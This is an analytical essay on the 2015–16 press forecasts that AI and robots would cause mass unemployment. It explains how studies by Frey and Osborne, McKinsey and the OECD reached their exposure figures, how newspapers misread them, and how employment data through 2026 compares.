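# The 2015–16 press forecasts of mass unemployment from AI, and what happened to those jobs

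## Where the job-loss numbers of 2015–16 came from

In 2015 and 2016 the press ran many articles warning that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would soon put a large share of workers out of a job. These forecasts gave a number or share of jobs that machines would remove, and often a date by which this would happen. The best known number, 47 percent of US employment, comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a working paper by two University of Oxford researchers. Other studies from 2015 and 2016 gave figures of 45 percent, 9 percent and 5 percent. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count, and none of the four figures is an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs.

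Machines had improved quickly in the years before, in areas where few economists had expected it. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) attributes the progress in self-driving cars, board games, translation and face recognition to much larger collections of data, graphics processors that run many calculations at once, and deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on examples. Until then, economists had mostly expected computers to take over routine work, which a programmer can describe in explicit rules. In 2004, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane still gave a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated for such rules. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, which Frey and Osborne took as a sign that computers were no longer limited to routine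 work. They also pointed to Baxter, a $22,000 robot that a factory worker could teach by guiding its arms, and to IBM's Watson, which cancer doctors in New York were using to help choose treatments.

High unemployment made the argument easier to believe. In 2013, years after the recession of 2008–09, the unemployment rate was still high across the advanced economies. Economists disagreed about the cause, but some blamed computers, and a 2011 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found that 44 percent of the firms that had cut staff since the financial crisis had done so through automation. Automation could plausibly explain why employers had laid people off and then hired slowly, but a long slump in spending produces much the same pattern.

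Whether a machine can do a job depends on what "job" means. A task is one activity within a job, such as reading a scan or backing a truck into a dock. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks, as defined by an official classification. Heavy truck drivers are one occupation, and accountants and auditors are another. A sector is a group of employers that make similar goods or services, so a truck driver employed by a supermarket chain belongs to the retail sector. An exposure estimate is a judgement of how much of a job machines could technically do. It is not a forecast of when, or whether, they will do it. The famous percentages came from studies that estimated exposure, though the studies did not always present their results that way.

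### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne took their data from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks of about 900 occupations and rates each one on standard scales. After merging some entries and dropping those without data, they had 702 occupations, which together accounted for 138 million jobs, or about 97 percent of US employment.

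They began by labelling 70 occupations by hand, working with a group of machine-learning researchers and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data was available, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and paralegals, and 33 got a 0, including surgeons, lawyers, chefs and waiters.

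The next step was to find measurable traits that might explain the labels. Frey and Osborne argued that some kinds of work would resist machines for another decade or two, and they called the obstacles bottlenecks. There were three, and nine O*NET ratings stood for them:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
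- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

Most of these ratings measure the level of ability a job requires. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, quickly packing oranges into crates is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

A classifier, a program that sorts new cases by their likeness to labelled ones, then extended the 70 labels to all 702 occupations. For an occupation with the nine ratings x, it estimates a hidden quantity f(x), which can take any value, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

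P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The automation risk score is 0.5 when f is 0 and about 0.94 when f is 2.75. Frey and Osborne modeled f with a Gaussian process, which does not fix the function's shape in advance but in effect assumes that it varies smoothly. Occupations with similar ratings therefore receive similar values of f, and an occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a score near 0.5.

The two authors tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, using 100 random splits. It averaged 0.894 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it measures only agreement with the people who did the labelling and could not show that they were right. The two authors noted that one can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable only once somebody has automated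 it.

The last step was to count the workers in high-risk occupations, meaning those with a score of 0.7 or more. On 2010 employment figures, 47 percent of US employment was at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The high-risk share depends a good deal on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, repeated the count with other cut-offs and got 64 percent at 0.5, 31 percent at 0.9 and 17 percent at 0.95.

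For accountants and auditors, for example, O*NET listed 17 tasks, from checking inventory against ledgers to interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The Oxford group gave the occupation a 1. The classifier, which compared the occupation's nine ratings with those of the other labelled occupations, returned a score of 0.94. That was above the 0.7 threshold, so the 47 percent included every accountant and auditor in the country, whether they reconciled invoices all day or spent the week questioning a client's managers.

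The scores did not always match the labels. Waiters were labelled 0 but scored 0.94, while surveyors were labelled 1 but scored 0.38. Seven of the 37 occupations labelled 1 scored below the high-risk threshold, and two of the 33 labelled 0 scored above it. Frey and Osborne saw these reversals as a strength, because the classifier could correct mistaken labels. Defending the study in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), they argued that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the classifier right. One chain shows that some restaurants can do without waiters, but it is weak evidence for a score that covers all restaurants.

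### What they claimed about timing

In their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explained that employers may find workers cheaper than machines, regulators or the public may hold up a technology, and technical progress is hard to predict. A machine that takes over some tasks may also just free the worker for others. They considered only the work that machines could take away, not any jobs that cheaper production might create.

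Elsewhere they made bolder predictions. In the introduction, they said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". When discussing the results, they suggested reading the risk scores as "a rough timeline", with computers probably replacing the high-risk occupations "relatively soon". In the conclusion, they added "perhaps over the next decade or two".

By 2018 many people had taken the figure to mean an employment apocalypse, and Osborne and Frey replied that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had "said nothing about the pace" of automation. They compared it with the decline of American agriculture, which employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. They thought an observer in 1900 who asked which jobs machines could take over would have reached a figure much like theirs. The comparison is fair as to the size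 of the number, and it also shows that exposure to automation need not lead to unemployment, since the decline of farm work did not leave 40 percent of Americans idle. Their claim about pace is harder to accept, because the study's scores also served as a rough timeline. Readers who came away with "47 percent within twenty years" had mistaken "could" for "will", but the study did give them a basis for the twenty years.

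### Objections to the labels

Every later step depends on the 70 labels, which Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, consider the weakest part of the method. "The Future of Employment" doesn't explain how the opinions of the people at the workshop were combined, and some of the labels are odd. Accountants were labelled automatable, but their 17 listed tasks include interpreting a firm's records, interviewing its staff and designing its bookkeeping systems, and it is hard to see how anyone who had read the list could call all of it automatable. Language models can now do some of the interpreting, but the question was about the equipment of 2013, which could not have done all 17 tasks.

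The wording of the question also pushed the answers upward, because labellers had to assume that the data were available, which left the work of collecting them out of each job. Coelli and Borland found that getting information was of average or above-average importance in 12 of the 13 professional and technical occupations labelled 1. They also suspect that technologists overrate technology, much as surgeons have overrated their operations. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it happened at this workshop.

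More damaging, to my mind's-eye reader of the method, is an inconsistency inside the model.

Across 698 occupations, Coelli and Borland found that higher ratings on each of the three measures of perception and manipulation went with higher risk scores. In theory, the scores should have been lower, because jobs that require dexterity or take place in cramped spaces are supposed to be harder to automate. Watch repairers, whose work depends heavily on finger dexterity, scored 0.99.

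Brandes and Wattenhofer made a different objection, that nobody could tell what a score meant. A score of 87 percent could be read to mean that every task in a job was 87 percent automatable, or that 87 percent of the tasks were fully automatable. Strictly, the score is the probability that machines could do the whole occupation, so neither reading is correct. Brandes and Wattenhofer distributed each occupation's Oxford score across its individual tasks, then recalculated the score from related tasks in other occupations. For more than half of the occupations, the new score was within 20 percentage points of the original. The score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 percent to 9 percent.

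### Counting activities, or single workers

*Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, published in McKinsey Quarterly in November 2015, split American work into roughly 2,000 activities. It assessed how far existing technology could supply the capabilities each activity needs, using a list of 18 that included fine motor skills, finding one's way through a physical space, producing language and sensing emotion. It estimated that technology already demonstrated could automate as much as 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do, worth about 2 trillion dollars a year in wages. Another 13 percent would follow if machines came to understand language as well as the median person.

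In the same analysis, McKinsey's researchers found that machines could do all of the activities in fewer than 5 percent of occupations, and at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. They therefore expected jobs to change more often than to vanish, and declined to give a definite view of the pace. In the Oxford study, loan officers have an automation risk score of 0.98, but McKinsey's researchers wrote that loan officers would spend less time on paperwork, process more loans and give more advice.

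Other researchers applied the Oxford scores to other countries by matching American occupations to foreign ones, and estimated that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland and 59 percent in Germany were at risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Bookkeeping clerks have an Oxford score of 0.98, yet only 24 percent of them can do their work without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the score is 0.92 and the share is 4 percent.

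Their alternative, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scored each worker individually. It used an international survey of what adults do at work. The survey records only broad occupational groups, so the researchers first assigned each American respondent all the Oxford scores in their group. They then used a regression to relate the scores to the respondent's tasks, education, income, sex and other traits. They gave more weight to scores that fitted a respondent's answers and repeated the calculation until the weights stopped changing. Finally, they applied the resulting equation to 21 countries and counted the workers who scored 70 percent or more. The share was 9 percent both in the United States and on average, and ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

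This figure has its own problems. Osborne and Frey pointed out that under such an equation a female taxi driver with a doctorate is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, which makes little sense. Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the gap at all. They attribute most of it to the survey's 39 broad groups, which hide differences between occupations. This pulls extreme scores toward the middle, so few workers score above 70 percent. A later OECD study found only 14 percent of jobs above that threshold, although the median job had a 48 percent probability of automation.

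The 9 percent estimate starts from the Oxford scores, and so from the same 70 labels. It is therefore not an independent assessment of what machines can do, and any error in the labels carries over to it. Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their own, lower estimate as a forecast of job losses.

### One technology, four percentages

A made-up economy with 100 workers in 20 occupations and one fixed set of machines shows how much the choice of what to count can change the result.

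| Workers | Share of each worker's hours that machines could do | Official description of the occupation looks high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5, all in one occupation | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | Yes |
| 38 | 55% | Yes |
| 53 | 30% | No |

The 4 workers and the 38 have the same occupations. The official descriptions of those occupations are mostly about records and forms, which machines can handle, but the 38 spend much of their day with customers and colleagues.

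Counting everyone in a high-risk occupation, as Frey and Osborne did, gives 5 + 4 + 38, or 47 percent of workers. Adding up hours, which is close to McKinsey's count of activities, gives (5 × 100 + 4 × 80 + 38 × 55 + 53 × 30) / 100, or 45 percent of all work. Counting only workers whose own job is at least 70 percent automatable, as Arntz and colleagues did, gives 5 + 4, or 9 percent. Counting only occupations that machines could do entirely gives 1 in 20, or 5 percent of occupations.

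The example is simplified, because the real studies also differed in their judgements of the technology, and the Oxford scores are probabilities, not shares of hours. But the machines are the same in all four counts, and none of the counts determines how many of the 100 people would lose their jobs. If employers cut staff in line with the hours saved, 45 people would lose their jobs, but nobody would have to if cheaper work brought in enough new customers.

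## What the press articles of 2015–16 predicted

The best-known press forecasts of 2015–16 used numbers from the exposure studies, or from bank and consultancy reports that repeated them. Some journalists changed a number's meaning, usually by writing "jobs" where the source had counted tasks. Others wrote articles that were more cautious than their headlines.

In a retrospective, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, used four headlines to represent the period: The Atlantic's "A World Without Work", The Telegraph's "Robots may shatter the global economic order within a decade", The Washington Post's "The brave new world of robots and lost jobs", and Forbes's "The Robots Will Steal All Our Jobs And No, They Won't Create New Ones". Talks by the Bank of England's chief economist in November 2015 and an American computer scientist in February 2016 led to more headlines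 of the same kind.

### Headlines and the texts below them

Derek Thompson's "A World Without Work" appeared in The Atlantic's July/August 2015 issue. Thompson took the Oxford study to mean that machines might be able to do half of American jobs within two decades. Despite his essay's title, he did not expect mass unemployment on that schedule. His only forecast with both a number and a date was that the United States was not remotely likely to have 30 or 50 percent unemployment within a decade. He expected a slower, steady downward pressure on wages and on the share of people aged 25 to 54 with full-time jobs. He thought work might eventually stop being central to life for a large part of society, but he did not say when, or for how many people.

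The Forbes headline is the most sweeping of the four because it covers all jobs. It is also the hardest to check, because it gives no date and so no single year's employment figure could refute it. It can't be taken as the view of Forbes as a whole, since the site published many outside contributors who disagreed with each other. In March 2015 Keay (2015), in *Why Robots Will Be The Biggest Job Creators In World History*, passed on a Forbes piece by John Tamny, who expected the labour saved by robots to release a surge of investment. Later that year another Forbes contributor, Denning (2015), in *The 'Jobless Future' Is A Myth*, called the belief that there would soon be no work for people "logical, obvious and wrong" and complained that the media had accepted it almost universally. Denning had a motive to exaggerate how many people held the view he was attacking, but his complaint is some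 evidence that the alarm was common.

The phrase "jobless future" is most closely associated with Vivek Wadhwa, a software entrepreneur and engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Bailey (2017), in *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?*, quotes Wadhwa as expecting machines to drive cars, make goods and do household chores, with little left for people to do. That forecast has no date, but Wadhwa gave one in June 2017, just after the period, in The Washington Post's *Why Universal Basic Income and tax breaks won’t save us*. He thought most jobs requiring human labour and intellect were likely to disappear over the next 15 years, or by about 2032. He also predicted that in less than five years, robots in Amazon's warehouses would load self-driving trucks, and drones would carry the goods on the last part of the trip.

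In the same article Wadhwa expected many new jobs, but not for the people who had lost the old ones, because they would lack the skills. This differs from predicting a jobless future, because total employment could hold up fairly well while many people who couldn't fill the vacancies did badly.

### Tasks that became jobs

On 5 November 2015, the Telegraph published *Robots may shatter the global economic order within a decade* (Evans-Pritchard, 2015), based on a 300-page report for investors by Bank of America Merrill Lynch. The headline used "may", but the first sentence began "Robots will take over 45pc of all jobs in manufacturing". Evans-Pritchard added that robots would cut labour costs by 9 trillion dollars within the same decade.

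Evans-Pritchard's Telegraph article changed the bank's forecast by turning tasks into jobs and "likely" into "will", and it left out the share that robots were already doing. *How the Robots Apocalypse Could Affect Medtech*, in the medical device trade magazine MD+DI, quotes the bank's sentence: robots were "likely to be performing 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025 versus 10% today". IZA World of Labor's *Looking for a hot investment?* (2015), a summary from the day after the Telegraph article, also refers to tasks and gives the same starting point of 10 percent.

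Suppose a factory's output takes 100 hours of work and tasks are measured in hours, though the bank's sentence does not specify a unit. At the start, robots do 10 of the hours and people do 90. Ten years later, robots do 45 and people do 55. If the factory makes no more than before, the hours of human work fall by 35 / 90, or 39 percent. If its output grows by 64 percent, people work as many hours as before, because 55 × 1.64 is about 90. So even if employers cut staff as far as the machines allowed, the bank's forecast implies a smaller loss than the newspaper's, and with enough growth in output it implies no loss.

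It is also unclear which factories the bank meant. The New Daily (2015), an Australian news site, applied the 10 percent to manufacturing in the United States, while Evans-Pritchard named no country and wrote about the global economy. If the figure is global, it covers many times more workers.

The 9 trillion dollar figure changed in a similar way. According to Chatham House (2018), a British foreign-policy institute, the bank expected robotics and AI to have an annual "impact value" of between 14 and 33 trillion dollars in ten years' time. The 9 trillion dollars in saved employment costs belonged to the upper end of that range, but Evans-Pritchard reported the upper end as the forecast. The figure also measures money saved and doesn't show how many people would lose their jobs.

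Much of the rest of the article is better supported. In the car industries of America, Europe and Japan, spot welding cost $8 an hour with a robot and $25 with a worker. The price of an advanced welding robot had fallen from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014. These are good reasons to expect factories to buy more robots. The evidence that people were already giving up on work was weaker. Evans-Pritchard wrote that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 without work had tripled since 1965, which is roughly right for men. For men and women together, the share had fallen because many women had taken paid jobs.

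He also cited Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics, who had argued in a paper for the bank Morgan Stanley that ageing populations would outweigh the effects of technology, leaving employers short of workers and pushing wages up. Evans-Pritchard noted that new industries had eventually employed the people who lost out to earlier machines, "or their children, at least", but his article ended by raising the possibility of a "jobless dystopia".

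David Ignatius made the same substitution in The Washington Post in August 2016, this time with McKinsey's figures. His column appeared under at least two headlines, "The brave new world of robots and lost jobs" and "When robots take all the jobs". Ignatius thought the presidential candidates were having the wrong debate by arguing about trade deals and infrastructure. He thought the bigger problem was how to provide decent work for the tens of millions of truck drivers, accountants, factory workers and clerks whose jobs, he wrote, "will disappear in coming years".

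The syndicated text, Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Brave New World of Robots and Lost Jobs* (2016), switches from work activities to jobs partway through. Ignatius first gave McKinsey's main result correctly, as 45 percent of work activities, and included the finding that machines could take over only 5 percent of occupations entirely. He gave 59 percent of activities for manufacturing and 73 percent of "the work" for hotels and restaurants. But for retailing he wrote that "53 percent of current jobs could be lost", and for finance and insurance that machines could replace 66 percent of jobs if they came to understand speech as well as people do. A shorter version, Miami Herald's *The brave new world of robots and lost jobs*, has the same wording for both of these sectors, so a careless cut by one subscribing newspaper cannot explain the switch.

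The retail and finance figures in McKinsey's July 2016 paper are shares of activities, like all the others. Retailers then employed nearly 16 million Americans, and a reader of the column would have expected more than 8 million of them to lose their jobs. The paper doesn't support that, because every shop assistant could keep a job, though a somewhat different one, even if 53 percent of retail activities were automated.

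Within days, another journalist drew the opposite conclusion from the same paper. Electronic Design's *Relentless march of robots imposes political challenges* (2016), dated 14 August, opened with the good news that automation would eliminate few occupations during the next decade. The bad news was that it would affect almost all jobs to some degree. This is a fairer account of the paper, in which the consultants expected automation to eliminate very few occupations entirely in that period.

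### Jobs "at risk"

Bank of America's report also quoted the Oxford numbers. Bournemouth University (2015) described the bank as citing recent research, including the Oxford work, in a report about the next 20 years. Taipei Times (2015) presented the numbers as the bank's own prediction, writing that the report "forecasts huge numbers of jobs being wiped out", affecting up to 35 percent of workers in the United Kingdom and 47 percent in the United States. The 47 percent figure was two years old by then and was not an estimate of job losses. Repetition by a large bank made it look like a separate finding, although the bank had only quoted the Oxford work.

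A week after the Telegraph article, the same research produced the most famous British number. On 12 November 2015 Andrew Haldane, chief economist of the Bank of England, spoke to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. As Haldane (2015), in *Labour’s share*, explained, the Bank had applied the Oxford method to the United Kingdom, multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it, and added up the results:

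jobs at risk = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃ + …

Here p is an occupation's probability and n is its number of workers. The total was up to 15 million jobs in the United Kingdom and 80 million in the United States.

Frey and Osborne had counted all the jobs in occupations above a probability threshold, whereas Haldane multiplied the number of jobs in every occupation by its probability of automation and added up the results. He mentioned probabilities of 95 percent for accountants, 33 percent for hairdressers and 15 percent for economists. With 100 workers in each of these occupations, Frey and Osborne's method would put 100 of the 300 jobs at high risk, all of them in accountancy. Haldane's method would give 95 + 33 + 15, or 143 jobs, including 33 in hairdressing. Yet Haldane told the unions in the same speech that hairdressers were safe, since nobody would choose a robot to cut their hair any time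 soon.

The sum gives a valid expected number if the scores really are probabilities, but it produces a larger total than counting only the high-risk jobs. About a third of British jobs fell into each of the Bank's three bands, with high risk starting at 66 percent and low risk ending at 33. When jobs are spread this evenly, the average probability is close to a half almost regardless of the details, and half of British employment was about 15 million. The high-risk band alone held roughly 10 million jobs.

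Haldane called the number a "broad brush estimate" of jobs that were "potentially automatable", and said that all such projections "may be far too pessimistic". Much of the speech gave evidence against mass unemployment. British productivity had grown by about 1.1 percent a year since 1750, yet the share of the population in work was still around half, much as in the early nineteenth century. Unemployment had just fallen to 5.3 percent, faster than the Bank's committee had predicted. He worried more about a widening gap in wages, because the jobs rated most likely to be automated were mostly the worst paid. But he took seriously the possibility that machines would one day leave people too little work to move into, and saw a risk of large-scale unemployment or underemployment if that happened.

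The Bank of England's news release, *Labour’s Share* (2015), mentioned "many millions" of jobs over "the next several decades" but left out the 15 million figure, which the newspapers included. Chu (2015) reported the speech in The Independent that evening, in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*. The story kept both "at risk" and the long horizon of "the coming decades", so it was more accurate than the Telegraph's account of the Bank of America report. But its headline attributed a warning to the Bank, although the speech began with the usual notice that its views were not necessarily the Bank's. A columnist's reply in City AM, *We’ve nothing to fear from job-killing automation*, called the number Haldane's "prediction", though still one about jobs at risk.

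### Vardi and 50 percent unemployment

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, spoke to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington on 14 February 2016. The university announced the talk a day earlier in a press release, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016). Vardi expected machines to be able to do almost any human job within 30 years. In the release, the university asked whether the global economy could adapt if this led to "greater than 50 percent unemployment", but did not forecast unemployment at that level.

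The reports repeated the warning but mostly left out the question. Sarah Knapton's story in The Telegraph had the headline "Robots will take over most jobs within 30 years experts warn", which a reader copied into the online discussion *Intelligent Robots Threaten Tens of Millions of Jobs*. Cookson (2016) wrote in the Financial Times article *AI and robots threaten to unleash mass unemployment, scientists warn* that intelligent machines would "soon" replace human workers in all sectors of the economy, although the Telegraph headline had allowed up to 30 years. Zillman (2016) was more careful in the text of *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work*, writing that further automation "could result in mass unemployment".

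The gloomy predictions came from Vardi himself. According to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, he said at the meeting that half of the world's population might not have a job within 30 years. He also noted that 10 percent of American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and he expected most of them to disappear. He suspected that in 25 or 30 years driving would be a hobby, and illegal on ordinary streets.

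GeekWire reported that Vardi's gauge was the labour force participation rate, the share of people who either have a job or are looking for one, rather than the unemployment rate, which counts only people looking for work. This changes the meaning of "half". The American participation rate was 62.4 percent, so more than 37 percent of people were already outside the labour force. Including the unemployed, who were just under 5 percent of the labour force, about 41 percent of people had no job.

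On that measure, reaching half would mean a rise of about 9 percentage points in 30 years. The official rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, including pensioners, so an ageing population would cause part of that rise even without automation. An unemployment rate above 50 percent, by contrast, would be about twice the Great Depression's peak. Vardi's forecast could therefore come true through a fairly undramatic change that almost nobody who read the headlines would have recognised. The confusion started with the university's release, which used the word "unemployment".

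### Replies printed at the time

Calmer forecasts also appeared throughout the period. In August 2015, Boing Boing's *Study* (2015) reported an analyst's forecast under a headline about robots taking "only 9.1 million" jobs. The analyst, J. P. Gownder, accepted that some jobs would disappear but expected automation to create many others, including new categories of work. Boing Boing's writer added that people joke all the time about the destruction of human labour but rarely speculate about how robotics could change the nature of work.

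The economist Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, gave the most precise reply to Ignatius. In CEPR (2016), he pointed out that if machines were replacing workers quickly, output per worker should be rising quickly. New figures that week showed it falling for a third quarter in a row. Over the previous six years it had grown by less than 0.5 percent a year, compared with 3.0 percent between 1995 and 2005.

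Baker then converted the 47 percent figure into a rate of productivity growth. If automation removes 47 percent of jobs over 20 years while output stays the same, 53 workers produce what 100 did. Output per worker therefore rises by a factor of 1.89, or about 3.2 percent a year (Baker has 3.1). American productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, when unemployment was low and wages rose rapidly.

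The first half of this argument is strong against the claim that robots were already taking jobs, and Ignatius did write of a "job implosion" so far. It is weaker against a forecast, since slow productivity growth before 2016 does not show what later machines would do, and Baker granted that things could change. The comparison with the postwar decades shows that the American economy had once absorbed change at this speed. It did so because people bought far more as production grew, but whether they would do so again was in dispute. A smaller problem is that Baker, though a critic of the forecast, discussed it in terms of jobs. He attributed a figure of 47 percent of jobs over two decades to a study that Ignatius cited, but the syndicated column gives McKinsey's figure of 45 percent of activities, with no deadline.

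Steven Pearlstein, Ignatius's colleague at the Post, accepted in a reply to the column, reprinted by Pakistan's Daily Times, that self-driving cars and intelligent software threatened millions of jobs, as the mechanical reaper and the computer had. He expected much dislocation, and a populist backlash if the winners did not pay for a better safety net. But he questioned the further claim that there would eventually not be enough work for everyone. Paul Wallace argued similarly in Fortune's *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Robots Stealing Your Jobs* (2016), a Reuters column from that December, and was more concerned about the quality of future jobs than about their number.

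These writers mostly agreed with the alarmed ones about what the machines could do, but disagreed about whether displaced workers would find other jobs. The exposure studies had left that question open.

### Which claims can be scored

The articles discussed here are a poor sample of the press. The R Street Institute picked its four headlines about a decade later, to show that the doomsayers had been wrong. It opened by saying that the headlines "all tell a consistent story", but they are consistent because it chose them for being alarming. Such a sample can show what some widely read articles predicted, but not what the press as a whole believed or how often a reader in 2015 would have met the opposite view. Forbes, for one, published both views. A fair estimate would need a random selection of articles about automation from those years.

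The articles are not independent of one another. Haldane's 15 million, Bank of America's 47 percent and Thompson's "half" are all based on the Oxford scores, which were derived from 70 hand-made labels.

The table sorts the main claims by whether their date had passed by December 2026. Some claims whose date has passed are still hard to check. Official statistics cover workers and wages, but nobody measures the share of manufacturing tasks that robots perform, so the Telegraph's mistaken version of the 45 percent claim is easier to test than the bank's original. Other dated forecasts from the same years came from outside these articles, including those by Gartner and the World Economic Forum, a bet about warehouse jobs, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists.

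| Claim | Made by | Date given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots load self-driving trucks at Amazon's warehouses, and drones finish the deliveries | Wadhwa, in The Washington Post, 2017 | Before mid-2022 | Passed |
| The United States does not reach 30 or 50 percent unemployment | Thompson, 2015 | Mid-2025 | Passed |
| Robots perform 45% of manufacturing tasks, up from 10% | Bank of America, quoted by MD+DI | 2025 | Passed, but hard to measure |
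| Robots take over 45% of manufacturing jobs | Evans-Pritchard, 2015 | November 2025 | Passed |
| Robots take 9 trillion dollars off labour costs | Evans-Pritchard, 2015 | November 2025 | Passed, but hard to measure |
| Most jobs requiring human labour and intellect disappear | Wadhwa, in The Washington Post, 2017 | About 2032 | Still running |
| Half of the world's population may have no job | Vardi, in GeekWire, 2016 | About 2045 | Still running |
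| Machines are capable of almost any human job | Vardi, 2016 | About 2046 | Still running |
| Jobs of tens of millions of drivers, accountants, factory workers and clerks disappear | Ignatius, 2016 | "Coming years" | Too vague |
| Up to 15 million UK jobs are at risk | Haldane, 2015 | Coming decades | Too vague: no number of losses predicted |
| Most US jobs that involve operating a vehicle disappear | Vardi, in GeekWire, 2016 | None | Too vague |
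| Technology presses slowly on wages and full-time work | Thompson, 2015 | None | Too vague: no size given |
| Robots take all jobs and create no new ones | Forbes headline | None | Too vague |

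## Employment and unemployment totals since 2015

The United States had no mass unemployment in the decade after the press forecasts, except for a few months during the Covid-19 pandemic. In November 2026, American employers had about 17 million more jobs on their payrolls than in 2015. The unemployment rate was lower than in 2015, and a larger share of people aged 25 to 54 had work. Any forecast that a large share of Americans would be jobless by the mid-2020s was therefore wrong. The totals are less useful for detecting smaller job losses, because growth elsewhere can hide them.

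The American figures come from two monthly surveys described in *The Employment Situation* (2026), the jobs release of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). One collects the number of people paid by about 119,000 businesses and public agencies. It leaves out most of the self-employed and counts a person with two jobs twice. The other covers about 60,000 households. It counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for a job and, unless a former employer is about to call them back, have looked for one in the past four weeks. The unemployment rate therefore excludes people who have given up looking.

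The prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job, does not have this problem. It also leaves out most students and pensioners, so it is the best single number for judging whether machines have left people without work. The rate averaged 80.0 percent in 2019 and 80.7 percent in 2023, according to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives 80.70 percent for November 2026.

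| United States | Payroll jobs | Unemployment rate | Prime-age employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, average | 142 million | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| 2019, average | 151 million | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| April 2020 | 130 million | 14.8% | about 70% |
| 2023, average | 156 million | 3.6% | 80.7% |
| November 2026 | 159 million | 4.0% | 80.7% |

About 105 million people aged 25 to 54 had a job in October 2026. At the 2015 employment rate, 4 to 5 million fewer would have had one.

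### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

The weakest recent figure is payroll growth. Employers added 885,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, an increase of only 0.6 percent. They cut 6,000 in November, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the previous two months' totals.

Economists disagreed about what this meant. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, wrote that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labour force, and that job growth had averaged only 47,000 a month over three months, but Berger thought the job market was slowly improving. The number of people available for work is growing so slowly, mainly because immigration is low, that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are enough to keep the unemployment rate steady.

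Berger's reading fits the other figures better. Unemployment was 4.6 percent in November 2025 (Calculated Risk, *November Employment Report*, 2025) and 4.0 percent a year later. If machines had been displacing workers faster than those workers could find new jobs, the rate should have risen. The November loss is also too small to mean much. BLS considers a monthly payroll change statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000, and Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that first estimates in 2025 changed by an average of 53,000 by the third release.

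Revised population estimates can also distort comparisons over time. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Berger traced this to a statistical break. Each January, BLS adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, so a comparison across January relies on two different sets of estimates. In an experimental BLS series that smooths out the break, the labour force grew by 337,000.

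In the October release, the number of unemployed people who had permanently lost their last job was 1.7 million, or 1 percent of the labour force. People who had been replaced by machines and were still looking for work would normally be in that group, along with those whose employers had gone bankrupt or moved abroad. The figure excludes people who had stopped looking or taken a worse job, but it is low enough to make it unlikely that automation had recently left a large number of people unemployed.

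### Britain and the OECD

Employment in the United Kingdom rose from about 31 million in late 2015 to about 34 million in late 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. Unemployment was just over 5 percent on both dates, though it fell below 4 percent in 2019 and again in 2022. Haldane estimated that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk, but not how many would be lost, so these totals cannot refute his estimate. They can only show whether losses on that scale had begun.

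Part of the increase in British employment came from population growth, much of it from immigration. The employment rate for people aged 16 to 64 rose only from about 74 to 75 percent, and it was above 75 percent just before the pandemic. Since then, more people have stopped working because of long-term illness. The British figures have also become less reliable because fewer households answer the survey behind them. The statistics office suspended some of its estimates in 2023 for this reason.

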